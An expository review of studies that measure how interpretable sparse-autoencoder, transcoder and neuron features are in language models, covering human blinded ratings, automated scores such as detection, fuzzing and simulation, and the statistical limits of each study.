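Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The paper was originally called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title focuses more on the failure of the metrics. The researchers used Pythia, a family of public language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training and with models whose weights were randomised. In one version they also randomised the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

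They scored 100 features from each autoencoder with detection and fuzzing, the tests in which a language model decides whether an explanation fits a text or its marked tokens. They summarized the results with AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect scorer. In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores.

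Heap and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated some of the experiments with a billion tokens instead of 100 million, so it was not caused by too little training data. They also trained very small autoencoders on the one-billion-parameter model. These reconstructed its activations much worse, but their features still had similar interpretability scores. So the scores failed to distinguish either trained models from random ones or good autoencoders from poor ones.

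To see what the scores were missing, Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. They used entropy, which in its general form is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$. If a feature responds to only one token, its entropy is 0. If it responds equally to eight tokens, its entropy is 3.

In the random versions of the largest model, features with higher entropy tended to have lower scores, so the easily explained features were mostly those that responded to few tokens. This relationship was weaker in the trained model because some features responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations. Heap and colleagues found such features only in trained models. An average score does not reveal them, just as the median did not reveal the better multi-token features in the 2023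 experiment.

The examples make the difference easier to see. In the untrained model, one feature responds to "trainers", one to "papers" and one to "Fest". In the trained model, one feature responds to "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic organisations. But not every feature in the trained model is clear. One has an explanation that lists hyphens, commas, prepositions and several other things, and its strongest examples include computer code.

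Some explanations are worse than the features they describe. For the "trainers" feature, the language model wrote that the feature responds to people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations. One of the strongest examples is about Asics shoes, and a person would probably have written "the word 'trainers'". Random models might therefore score even higher with a better explainer.

Heap and colleagues suggest a reason why random networks keep information about individual words. Suppose an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is a combination of a few active properties $\mathbf{z}$, each with its own direction in a matrix $D$, plus some noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. If a layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$, the result is

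$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

The same few properties are still active, but their directions are now given by $WD$. If one of them was "this token is 'trainers'", an autoencoder can still find it. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in small simulations with artificial data, a random two-layer network still produced activations that an autoencoder could rebuild from few features. This worked almost as well when the input was random noise with no such properties. The random network may therefore create some apparent structure as well as preserve structure already in the input, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

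Heap and colleagues' evidence comes from automated metrics, so it doesn't show whether people would distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Someone who saw only the highlighted examples would probably find the "trainers" feature very easy to interpret. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They recommend that researchers routinely score a random model for comparison and develop measures of how abstract features are.

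In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the original version, one commenter pointed out that all three random-model features in the appendix were single-token features. The commenter considered the results valid but, after reading replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers, thought they were partly due to how explanations were generated and scored. This fits the entropy results. It also means the objection applies more to the scores than to sparse autoencoders, though anyone who uses those scores to show that an autoencoder works still has to answer it.

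*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests the autoencoder instead of the language model, by comparing fully trained autoencoders with ones in which some components keep their random starting values throughout training. The automated interpretability scores were 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders and 0.87 for the partly random ones. An autoencoder can therefore score almost as high when some of its components are never trained.

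## The 2024 comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Anthropic researchers compared features with neurons again, this time in Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of their evidence comes from judgments by another model, Claude 3 Opus. The human evaluation was smaller than in 2023, and the researchers don't describe any blinding.

### What people did by hand

Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen features and 50 randomly chosen neurons. They write that the neurons seemed much less interpretable and typically activated in several unrelated contexts. They don't report scores, a rating scale or how many people did the inspection.

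This is weaker evidence than Jermyn's rating of the one-layer model. Many of the researchers had worked on the 2023 paper and had good reason to expect features to be clearer, and they describe no safeguard against that expectation affecting their judgement. Random sampling at least prevented them from picking the best features. The inspection suggests that the 2023 result also holds in a much larger model, but it doesn't estimate how much clearer features are than neurons.

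The features and neurons also came from different parts of Sonnet, whereas in 2023 both came from the same layer. The researchers trained the autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle of the model. The residual stream is a running total to which each layer adds its output. It has no neurons, so the researchers used neurons from the layers that feed into it. Some of the difference between the features and neurons could be due to where they came from rather than to the autoencoder.

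One small check makes this less likely. For a few concepts, the researchers built another direction in the same residual stream by subtracting the activations on text without the concept from those on text with it. They viewed these directions in the same display as the features and could not interpret any of the directions from the activating examples. But they built each direction from very few texts and compared the directions with features they had already selected as interesting.

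Elsewhere in the paper, a human rater judged explanations to test whether the autoencoder had a feature for a given concept. The researchers gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active features on the last token and had Sonnet explain them. The rater then decided whether any explanation specifically indicated the concept. Mentioning physicists "such as" Feynman was not specific enough, but mentioning physicists, "especially" Feynman, just barely was. In the largest autoencoder, the researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all. The rater did not compare features with neurons.

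### The automated comparison

For the main comparison, Claude 3 Opus explained 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predicted their activations on new text, following the 2023 protocol. The features scored significantly higher on average. In a second test, Opus rated the specificity of activations for random features and for random neurons from the preceding layer, and the features' ratings were significantly higher.

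These samples are random, so they are better evidence about typical features than the paper's detailed examples. But the researchers do not report human ratings of the same 200 units, so nobody can calculate how well Opus's scores match human judgement in Sonnet. They also did not compare these units with features from a shuffled or untrained copy of Sonnet. In the one-layer model, such features got higher activation scores from Claude than the real ones because so many responded to a single token.

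Some of Sonnet's features clearly respond to more than a single token. One activates on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also activates on division by zero and on invalid input to a function. The researchers found this feature by looking for ones that activate on code, so it doesn't show how common such features are in a random sample.

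### Why low correlations with neurons are a different result

Because the residual stream contains the output of all earlier layers, a feature could just copy a neuron from one of them, and researchers could then look at the neuron directly without needing the autoencoder. To test this, Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of features from the autoencoder with about one million features and correlated each with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers also looked at the best matches for some random features and found that the neuron and the feature had almost nothing in common.

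This shows that most features are not copies of neurons, but it doesn't show that they are easier to interpret. A random direction in activation space would probably also correlate weakly with every neuron, and few people would expect it to have a clear meaning.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises a different objection, that 0.3 is a remarkably high correlation. The critic simulated unrelated random activations, assuming about 240,000 neurons and 100,000 tokens, and the best match never reached a correlation of 0.02. So the features must be related to individual neurons in some way.

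Superposition offers one possible explanation. Suppose that a feature is either on or off and responds to one rare kind of text. A neuron responds equally strongly to this kind and to others that are just as common and never overlap, making $k$ kinds in total. The correlation between them is then approximately

$$r \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With 11 kinds of text, the correlation is 0.30. A neuron can therefore correlate this strongly with a feature even though ten of every eleven of its activations are on other kinds of text. This is only an illustration, because real activations vary in strength, but it shows that a correlation of 0.3 can be far above chance even when the feature and the neuron have very different meanings.

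### How Claude 3 Opus rated specificity

Bricken and colleagues had used short programs to recognise Arabic script or DNA, but no such program exists for a topic such as brain science. For Sonnet, the researchers therefore had Opus apply the 0 to 3 specificity scale. The table paraphrases the scale and adds invented examples for a feature described as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

| Grade | Meaning | Highlighted text in the example |
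|---|---|---|
| 0 | The description is completely irrelevant to the whole excerpt, compared with ordinary internet text | "flour" in a cake recipe |
| 1 | It is related to the excerpt, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text | "lunch" in a travel diary that mentions the bridge much earlier |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text near it | "Bay Bridge" in an article about San Francisco |
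| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text | "Golden Gate" in a sentence about the bridge |

The researchers applied the scale to four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They chose features with straightforward meanings to make Opus's ratings more reliable, and they say these features are not representative. They took roughly 1,000 activations per feature from the autoencoder's training data, and the strongest activations all fitted the descriptions very well.

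The researchers manually checked a number of examples to make sure Opus generally handled them correctly, according to a footnote. They don't say how many they checked or how often they disagreed with Opus. This check could have caught obvious mistakes, but without those figures, readers can't calculate a kappa or tell whether Opus was stricter than a person would be.

Specificity fell as the activations became weaker, and Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The strength of an activation might represent how confident Sonnet is that a concept is present, or a feature might respond weakly to related ideas, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to do with other San Francisco landmarks. In both cases, the weak activations would be meaningful. They could also be errors, caused by an autoencoder that separates features imperfectly or by interference between features with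 overlapping directions. Or the description might be slightly wrong in a way that is only noticeable at low activations.

Raters are also most likely to disagree about weak activations. For example, the transit feature responds weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. One rater might see a connection between tunnels and holes and give a 1, while another might give a 0.

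### What specificity leaves out

The Golden Gate Bridge feature could have perfect specificity and still fail to activate on half of all mentions of the bridge. The researchers use "sensitivity" to mean how reliably a feature activates on texts that fit its description.

Templeton and colleagues explain that sensitivity is hard to measure because they have no unbiased way to generate texts about a concept. A feature may also represent something narrower than people can tell from the display. It would then not respond to some texts that fit the description, even though it was working correctly.

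As a basic check, Anthropic's researchers used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, after removing English text in brackets. The feature was strongly active on every version and had the highest average activation of all features. This shows that it can respond to the bridge in languages as different as Korean and Greek, but an encyclopedia's opening sentence is an easy case. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests searching a large collection of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and measuring the feature's activation each time. That would include passing mentions but miss texts that describe the bridge without naming it.

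### The Golden Gate Bridge objection

The same critic argues that "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" is a misleading name. The critic estimates by eye from the paper's graph that the name fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. Opus rated the typical text that activates the feature as irrelevant to the bridge.

The paper already contains a partial answer. The researchers acknowledge that the feature also activates, more weakly, on other things, but this doesn't concern them much because the largest activations affect Sonnet most. They also report that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The critic accepts that very high activations correspond to the bridge.

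How much the objection matters depends on how the feature is used. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour can set the feature to a high value and ignore its weak activations, but those activations matter when the feature is used as a detector. The critic gives the example of shutting down an AI system whenever its "code error" feature is active. This would cause many false alarms, while a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

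In a comment on the post, a former co-author of the critic proposes weighting each activation by its strength. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of a feature's activations are about the bridge, with an average strength of 8, and the other 90% have an average strength of 0.5. The feature is then 10% about the bridge if all activations count equally, but $0.8/(0.8+0.45)$, or 64%, if they are weighted by strength. The commenter adds that weak activations still matter somewhat, since removing them makes the model's predictions slightly worse.

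An average specificity rating therefore means little unless readers know how the researchers sampled the activations. The researchers avoided this problem for the four features by plotting ratings separately for each activation level.

### A blinded comparison of autoencoders

Anthropic's interpretability team also publishes short updates on preliminary work, which it asks readers to treat like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. In a 2024 update, the team describes a blinded human test that compares different types of autoencoder but does not include neurons.

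The autoencoder types differ in how they limit the number of active features. A standard autoencoder penalises feature activations, which also makes them weaker than they should be. Two newer types, TopK and gated autoencoders, avoid this. TopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the most active features for each token, and gated ones compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Both reconstruct the model's activations more accurately at the same level of sparsity, but the team wanted to know whether the features were still interpretable.

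The team scored 100 features without knowing which autoencoder each came from. The display showed the strongest examples and the first seven activation intervals. It left out the lower intervals because the new autoencoder types have noticeably different patterns of weak activation, which would have revealed the type. This addresses a weakness of the 2023 rating, whose display may have shown which units were features, but it also means the scores don't cover weak activations.

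Raters scored each feature from 1 to 5 for consistency and for complexity. For consistency, 1 meant no discernible pattern and 5 meant a clear pattern without exceptions. For complexity, a feature for a single token got 1, while one that responded to a theme such as "feelings of togetherness" in varied contexts got 5. Under the 2023 rubric, a feature for a single word could get full marks for its activations. The separate complexity score lets raters record that such a feature is perfectly clear but simple.

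The team found no discernible difference between the autoencoders, but it compared only 100 features. If each autoencoder had 25 features and scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, for example, two averages would have to differ by about 0.55 points to be clearly distinguishable. The team also warns that its error bars are probably too narrow, because a few unintelligible features can change the average considerably.

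A random sample can also miss rare types of features that strongly affect the model. One TopK autoencoder had only 54 features that were active on more than 1% of tokens, so a sample of 100 would probably include none of them. The team separately inspected the most frequently active features of a similar autoencoder and found no serious problem. In another autoencoder, which allowed 100 active features per token, dozens of features were active on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable.

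Finally, the team used the 2023 simulation method to score 200 to 250 features from each of four autoencoders. The new types scored as well as a standard autoencoder that reconstructed activations much less accurately. The team notes that the test may have been easier for the new types because they have fewer weak activations.

The human and automated results agree, but this is weak evidence that the automated score tracks human judgement, because random scores would also have shown no difference between the autoencoders. Comparing the human and automated scores feature by feature would have been more informative, but the team doesn't report how closely they matched.

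### New tests without human ratings

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2024) introduced two further tests, both answered by Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model. In the contrastive test, Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a certain concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. Haiku is then given examples of what activates a feature that is active on only one of the sentences, and guesses which one. The test is meant to catch cases like a "flower" feature that responds to a description of one kind of flower but not another.

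In the sort test, Haiku receives the strongest examples for two features and predicts which feature is more likely to respond to a new example. Like intruder detection, both tests work without a written explanation. Random guessing is right half the time in both.

The team chose these tests from many possible versions by how well they tracked the autoencoder's loss, which combines reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Based on earlier experiments, the team strongly expected autoencoders with a lower loss to have better features. If the loss is a poor guide to what people can understand, the tests may be unreliable for the same reason.

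The team had already seen such a problem with a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, which improved the usual technical measures but produced features that were harder to interpret. The problem had disappeared by August, after other changes to training, though the team did not establish why. The newer types of autoencoder did better than the standard one on the new tests. The team advises against reading much into the small differences among the newer types, because the tests probably can't measure them reliably.

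## Google DeepMind's blinded comparisons with several raters

In two 2024 studies, researchers at Google DeepMind also used blinded ratings to compare types of autoencoder, dividing the work among five or more people. Their results therefore depend less on one person's standards than Anthropic's 2023 rating does. But they didn't report how often two people agreed about the same feature in either study.

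### The Gated SAE study

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced gated autoencoders in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and found that these often need only half as many active features as standard ones to reconstruct their input with comparable accuracy. This would be less useful if the features were harder to understand, so the team had people rate features of both types.

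The researchers trained autoencoders on two public language models, Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B, at three sites: the attention output, the output of the neuron layer and the residual stream. They used five layers of Pythia, giving 15 combinations of site and layer. Each of five raters judged one standard and one gated feature from every combination, for 30 features per rater and 150 in total. They used four layers of Gemma, giving 12 combinations. Six of the seven raters judged one feature of each type per combination and the seventh judged two of each, for a total of 192 features.

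Each rater was an author of the paper or a colleague with experience of interpreting features. They saw the features in random order and weren't told the autoencoder type, site or layer. Because of a debugging problem, they rated Gemma's attention features separately, so they knew the site of those features. For each feature, the rater looked for an explanation of its behaviour, especially in the strongest examples, wrote it down and then answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether the feature was interpretable. This is more lenient than Jermyn's rubric, since a feature could get a "Yes" without doing well in the weak intervals.

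### What pairing adds

Using several raters makes the result less dependent on one person, but it also adds variation because some raters are stricter than others. Rajamanoharan and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each gated feature with a standard feature from the same model, site and layer, rated by the same person.

Suppose that a rating is the sum of the average for the autoencoder type ($\mu$), the rater's leniency ($r$), the effect of the site and layer ($s$), the clarity of the particular feature ($f$) and an error in that one judgement ($e$). Within a pair, $r$ and $s$ are the same for both features, so they cancel:

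$$y_G - y_B = (\mu_G - \mu_B) + (f_G - f_B) + (e_G - e_B)$$

Here $G$ stands for the gated autoencoder and $B$ for the standard (baseline) one. A strict rater lowers both ratings and leaves the difference unchanged. The clarity of the features doesn't cancel, because the two features in a pair come from different autoencoders and may be unrelated.

The researchers counted "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2. Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The interval was −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia alone and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma alone. They also used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the pairs by the size of the difference and compares the ranks favouring each type. The one-sided p-value was 0.06, so if the types were equally interpretable, a result at least this favourable to gated features would occur about 6% of the time.

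A contingency table counts the pairs with each combination of answers, which shows how such an average arises. The table below uses 100 invented pairs with about the same average difference and spread as in the study.

| | Gated: No | Gated: Maybe | Gated: Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard: No** | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| **Standard: Maybe** | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| **Standard: Yes** | 10 | 5 | 40 |

The answers are the same in 51 pairs. The gated feature does better in 30 and the standard feature in 19, so the gated features finish 13 points ahead over 100 pairs, an average of 0.13 points per pair. The two features in a pair can differ by much more than this average. In the real study, the width of the confidence interval implies that these differences had a standard deviation of about 1 point, roughly eight times the average difference.

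Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that gated features are at least as interpretable as standard ones, but that they can't definitively call them more interpretable. The weaker claim is enough for their purpose, which was to check whether the better reconstruction made features less interpretable. Since the confidence interval starts at 0, a large loss of interpretability is unlikely. The standard autoencoders had 50% more features than the gated ones, to make up for the extra computation that gated ones need in training.

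Most of the gated features' advantage came from the output of the neuron layer, where they scored 0.40 points higher (p = 0.003). The difference was 0.05 at the attention output and −0.07 in the residual stream. Each figure comes from only 57 pairs, and the researchers report about 20 tests in the same appendix, so some low p-values would occur by chance. The neuron-layer result has a low enough p-value to be worth testing again with new features.

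### Whether two raters judged the same feature

Each feature seems to have had only one rater. Five raters with 30 features each make 150 ratings, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues report 150 features. For Gemma, there were 192 ratings and 192 features. If so, percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa can't be calculated.

The researchers tested whether some raters gave higher ratings than others. The p-value was 0.03 for Gemma, 0.13 for Pythia and 0.01 for both models together, though the last figure is harder to interpret because the raters rated different proportions of Pythia and Gemma features. The researchers take these results as weak evidence that raters differed and that the labelling is still partly subjective.

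Such a test can detect differences in leniency but not disagreement about particular features. Two raters who each answer "Yes" for half their features would look equally strict, but they might have disagreed about which features deserved a "Yes" if they had judged the same ones.

Giving each feature a single rater was sensible for comparing autoencoders. A second rating of the same feature only reduces the error $e$, while rating a new feature also averages out differences in clarity. But with one rating per feature, nobody can separate $f$ from $e$. If two features in a pair get different ratings, one may be clearer, or the rater may have misjudged one of them. Having all five Pythia raters rate the same ten features would have added 50 ratings and given a rough estimate of their agreement.

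In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors collectively inspected 30 random features per autoencoder. They expected errors in both directions, because they could be overconfident about a polysemantic feature or miss an abstract one. Separate verdicts, rather than joint ones, would have given some idea of how common these errors were.

### JumpReLU autoencoders, rated by people and by Gemini

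A JumpReLU autoencoder has a learned threshold $\theta$ for each feature. It sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves stronger ones unchanged:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared JumpReLU autoencoders with gated and TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B. They used 81 autoencoders, covering the three types at three layers, three sites and three levels of sparsity. Five raters each judged one feature from every autoencoder in random order, which gave 405 ratings, or 135 per type.

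This time raters saw examples from the full range of activations and judged whether each feature was mostly monosemantic, a harder test than finding an explanation for the strongest examples. They again answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", and the distribution of answers was similar for all three types.

Ratings described as "similar" could still differ moderately. If 60% of the answers for two types were "Yes", for example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would extend about 12 percentage points in either direction. The researchers gave a separate interval for each answer and type but did not report a paired test, although every rater had judged all the types at the same sites and layers. They also did not report agreement between raters. They followed the design of the Gated study closely, so each rater probably had different features, as in that study.

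For the automated scores, Google DeepMind had Gemini Flash write explanations and simulate activations for 1,000 features from each of 154 autoencoders. Gemini predicted activations on the same texts it had used to write the explanation, this time without seeing the true values. An explanation that fits only those texts can therefore score higher than it would in Anthropic's 2023 version, which used new texts.

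The average correlation was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated features, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the improvement "small but notable". The scores varied far more within each type than between types. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a large public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders, describes the same human and automated results as showing "little discernible difference" between the three types.

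The automated scores were slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated autoencoders, while the human ratings gave no clear order. This doesn't mean that Gemini's scores conflict with the raters', because the automated comparison had about 50,000 features per type, enough to detect a very small difference in the average, while the human comparison had only 135. The nearly equal averages also don't show that the automated score tracks human judgement, for the same reason as in Anthropic's comparison of autoencoder types.

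Rajamanoharan and colleagues report only the distributions for each type and did not compare the scores with the human labels feature by feature. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, so if the researchers drew both samples at random, only about three of the 405 human-rated features would also have had a score from Gemini. Using Gemini to score the other 402 would have increased the total amount of scoring by less than 0.3%.

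The human study also had no group of features that the raters should have found unclear. The automated study included one, from an autoencoder with random weights, whose features scored markedly lower than trained ones but still above zero on average. Without such a group, it's hard to tell whether the three types were equally clear or the raters were too lenient to notice a difference. The partly random autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* would make an even harder control, because their automated scores were almost as high as those of fully trained ones.

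As in Anthropic's comparison, the human sample probably contained none of the very frequent features, which tend to be less interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders have more features that are active on over 10% of tokens than gated ones do, though these make up less than 0.06% of all features. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, that could be up to 79. If each is active on 10% of tokens, about eight of them are active on an average token. Fewer than 100 features are active on a token in total, so these few can make up a noticeable share of the active features.

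### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a neuron layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding its own input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) wanted to use transcoders to trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones, so they needed to know whether people could understand transcoder features. Their group overlapped with Google's, as Nanda also co-wrote the Gated and JumpReLU papers.

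They took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder, both trained on the input to the same neuron layer of Pythia-410M. They shuffled the features, looked at the examples that activated each one most strongly, and recorded whether there seemed to be a pattern. They looked up where each feature came from only after judging all 100.

| | Transcoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
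| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| *Interpretable features that respond to a single token in any context* | *6* | *16* |

Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that transcoder and autoencoder features are about equally interpretable. The shares are 82% for the transcoder and 76% for the autoencoder. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 points in favour of the autoencoder to 22 in favour of the transcoder, so the result is compatible with equality and also with a fairly large advantage for the transcoder.

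The difference is larger in the last row, which excludes single-token features. There, 35 of the transcoder's features (70%) are interpretable, compared with 22 of the autoencoder's (44%). Someone who wants features that capture more than individual words might therefore prefer the transcoder. But the researchers don't say whether they identified the single-token features before or after looking up the types, so this difference may be less protected from bias than the main result.

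*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) later reported that transcoders generally had higher automated scores, averaged over detection and fuzzing, than sparse autoencoders with the same number of features and the same reconstruction error. Transcoders also scored higher in the human comparison, but the difference was too small to confirm the direction.

### How many features a small difference requires

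All three human studies compare kinds of learned feature with each other, and none includes neurons. The differences between these kinds are much smaller than the gap between features and neurons in Anthropic's 2023 rating, so they take more ratings to detect and rater error can hide them more easily.

Suppose that 76% of one type's features are interpretable, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' autoencoder, and 86% of another's. The number of features needed from each type is approximately

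$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With $p_1 = 0.76$ and $p_2 = 0.86$, this gives $7.85 \times 0.303 / 0.01$, or about 238 features per type. The chance of detecting the difference would be about 25% with 50 features per type, as in the transcoder study, and about 56% with 135, as in the JumpReLU study. Pairing can improve these chances if raters or layers differ a lot.

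The calculation assumes that raters are always right. If they misjudge 10% of features, in both directions, the observed shares become 70.8% and 78.8%. The difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8, and the number of features needed almost doubles.

| True shares judged interpretable | Features per type, no rater error | Features per type, 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 76% and 81% | 1,056 | 1,939 |
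| 76% and 86% | 238 | 459 |
| 76% and 10% | 5 | 10 |

The last row represents a gap like the one between features and neurons, with an invented 10% for the neurons. The formula is only rough for such small samples, but a few dozen ratings would clearly be enough even with careless raters. For a 10-point difference, the same error rate means rating more than 400 additional features across the two types. The 10% error rate is also invented, and none of the three studies provides a real figure, because none reports repeated ratings of the same features.

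## EleutherAI's tests with people and language models on the same task

Anthropic and Google DeepMind collected human and automated scores for the same types of feature but didn't report how well the scores matched on individual features. Researchers at EleutherAI reported this in two studies. Paulo and colleagues had people grade written explanations and correlated the grades with five automated scores. Two members of the team later gave people and language models the same task, which required no explanations, and found closer agreement.

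### Human grades for explanations

When EleutherAI first presented detection and fuzzing in July 2024, it compared them only with simulation. The average of the two new scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. The researchers treated the comparison as a sanity check because they didn't regard simulation as ground truth.

Paulo and colleagues then asked people to read a text with a feature's explanation and grade the explanation from 1 to 4. A 1 meant that the explanation was unrelated to the text, a 2 that it was vaguely related, a 3 that it described something in the text but was incomplete, and a 4 that it described the tokens on which the feature was active. The scale resembles the one Claude 3 Opus used to rate specificity for Anthropic. People graded 700 texts for 81 explanations, with at least five texts for each, and the researchers averaged the grades for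 each explanation.

| Automated score | What it tests | Spearman correlation with human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Whether a model can tell if the right tokens are marked | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Whether a model can predict the activation at each token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether a model can tell which texts activate the feature | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Whether the explanation makes activating texts easier for a model to predict | 0.34 |
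| Embedding | Whether a small model represents the explanation and the activating texts by similar vectors | 0.32 |

All 81 explanations were for features, so a large gap between features and neurons can't have inflated these correlations. But the sample is small enough that the order of the top three scores could easily change in a new one. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.72 for detection.

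People and models also judged different things. The top grade makes sense only for a text that activates the feature, so people apparently saw only such texts and could not penalise an explanation for also covering texts on which the feature is inactive. Detection and fuzzing do penalise this. An explanation that is too broad might therefore get a 4 from people and a low detection score, even if both scores are accurate for what they measure.

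The automated scores sometimes disagree with each other for similar reasons. On 800 explanations, simulation had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing but 0.44 with detection. One explanation, which described web links containing query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. For fuzzing, the model only had to recognise that the marked text was a link of this kind, while for simulation it had to work out which parts of the link activated the feature. Another explanation, which described verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection, because it fits the marked words but almost any text contains such a verb. A person grading activating texts would probably give both explanations fairly good grades, which may be why fuzzing correlated best with the human grades.

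Human-written explanations did not score better than those by language models. For the July 2024 post, Gonçalo Paulo wrote explanations for 35 features of GPT-2, and EleutherAI found them similar to the models' explanations. In the later paper, human explanations had median scores of 0.75 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 70B, a public model from Meta. The models may explain features as well as people do. But EleutherAI warns in the post that people don't always write explanations that suit these tests, and that explanations people find good may need different metrics.

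### Features and neurons

Paulo and colleagues also used fuzzing and detection to compare features with neurons. Neurons are active on far more tokens than features are, so the researchers counted only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token as active. The table shows median scores, where guessing would give about 0.5.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
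| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons per token | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features from the neuron layer's output | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons per token | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| *Features of a randomly initialised autoencoder* | *0.55* | *0.54* |
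| *Random explanations* | *0.51* | *0.51* |

Making the neurons sparser raised their scores a little, but they still scored well below the autoencoder features. In Llama, even the sparser neurons scored only about as high as features from an autoencoder with random weights.

The control roughly equalises how many units are active on each token, but not how often each unit is active. Gemma 2 9B has about 14,000 neurons per layer, so if 32 count as active on each token, the average neuron is active on about one token in 450. The larger autoencoder also has a few dozen active features per token, but it has 131,000 features in total, so the average feature is active much less often. The smaller autoencoder, with 16,000 features and typically 35 to 50 active per token, is a closer match, since its average feature is active on one token in 330 to 470. Its features still scored 0.11 higher than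 the top 32 neurons in both tests.

This is better evidence than a comparison with unmodified neurons, and the control probably favours the neurons because it removes their weaker activations, which are usually the hardest to explain. However, a language model produced all these scores. People graded only explanations of features, so the correlation of 0.69 doesn't show that fuzzing also tracks human judgement for neurons, or that people would consider a gap of 0.11 large.

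### How SAEBench uses the human grades

Karvonen and colleagues also rely on this comparison with human grades for the automated interpretability test in SAEBench, citing Paulo and colleagues for the finding that language models' judgements correlate with human ones. SAEBench's score is a form of detection, so the relevant correlation is the 0.59 for detection, not the 0.69 for fuzzing.

Their test also differs from the one Paulo and colleagues gave to both people and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judges 14 texts per feature. Ten are random, two have the strongest activations, and two come from a sample weighted towards strong activations. A judge that always answered "inactive" would get 10 of the 14 right, or 71%, as long as none of the random texts activated the feature. If a judge's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 14 texts has a standard error of about 11 percentage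 points, compared with about 3 points on 200 texts.

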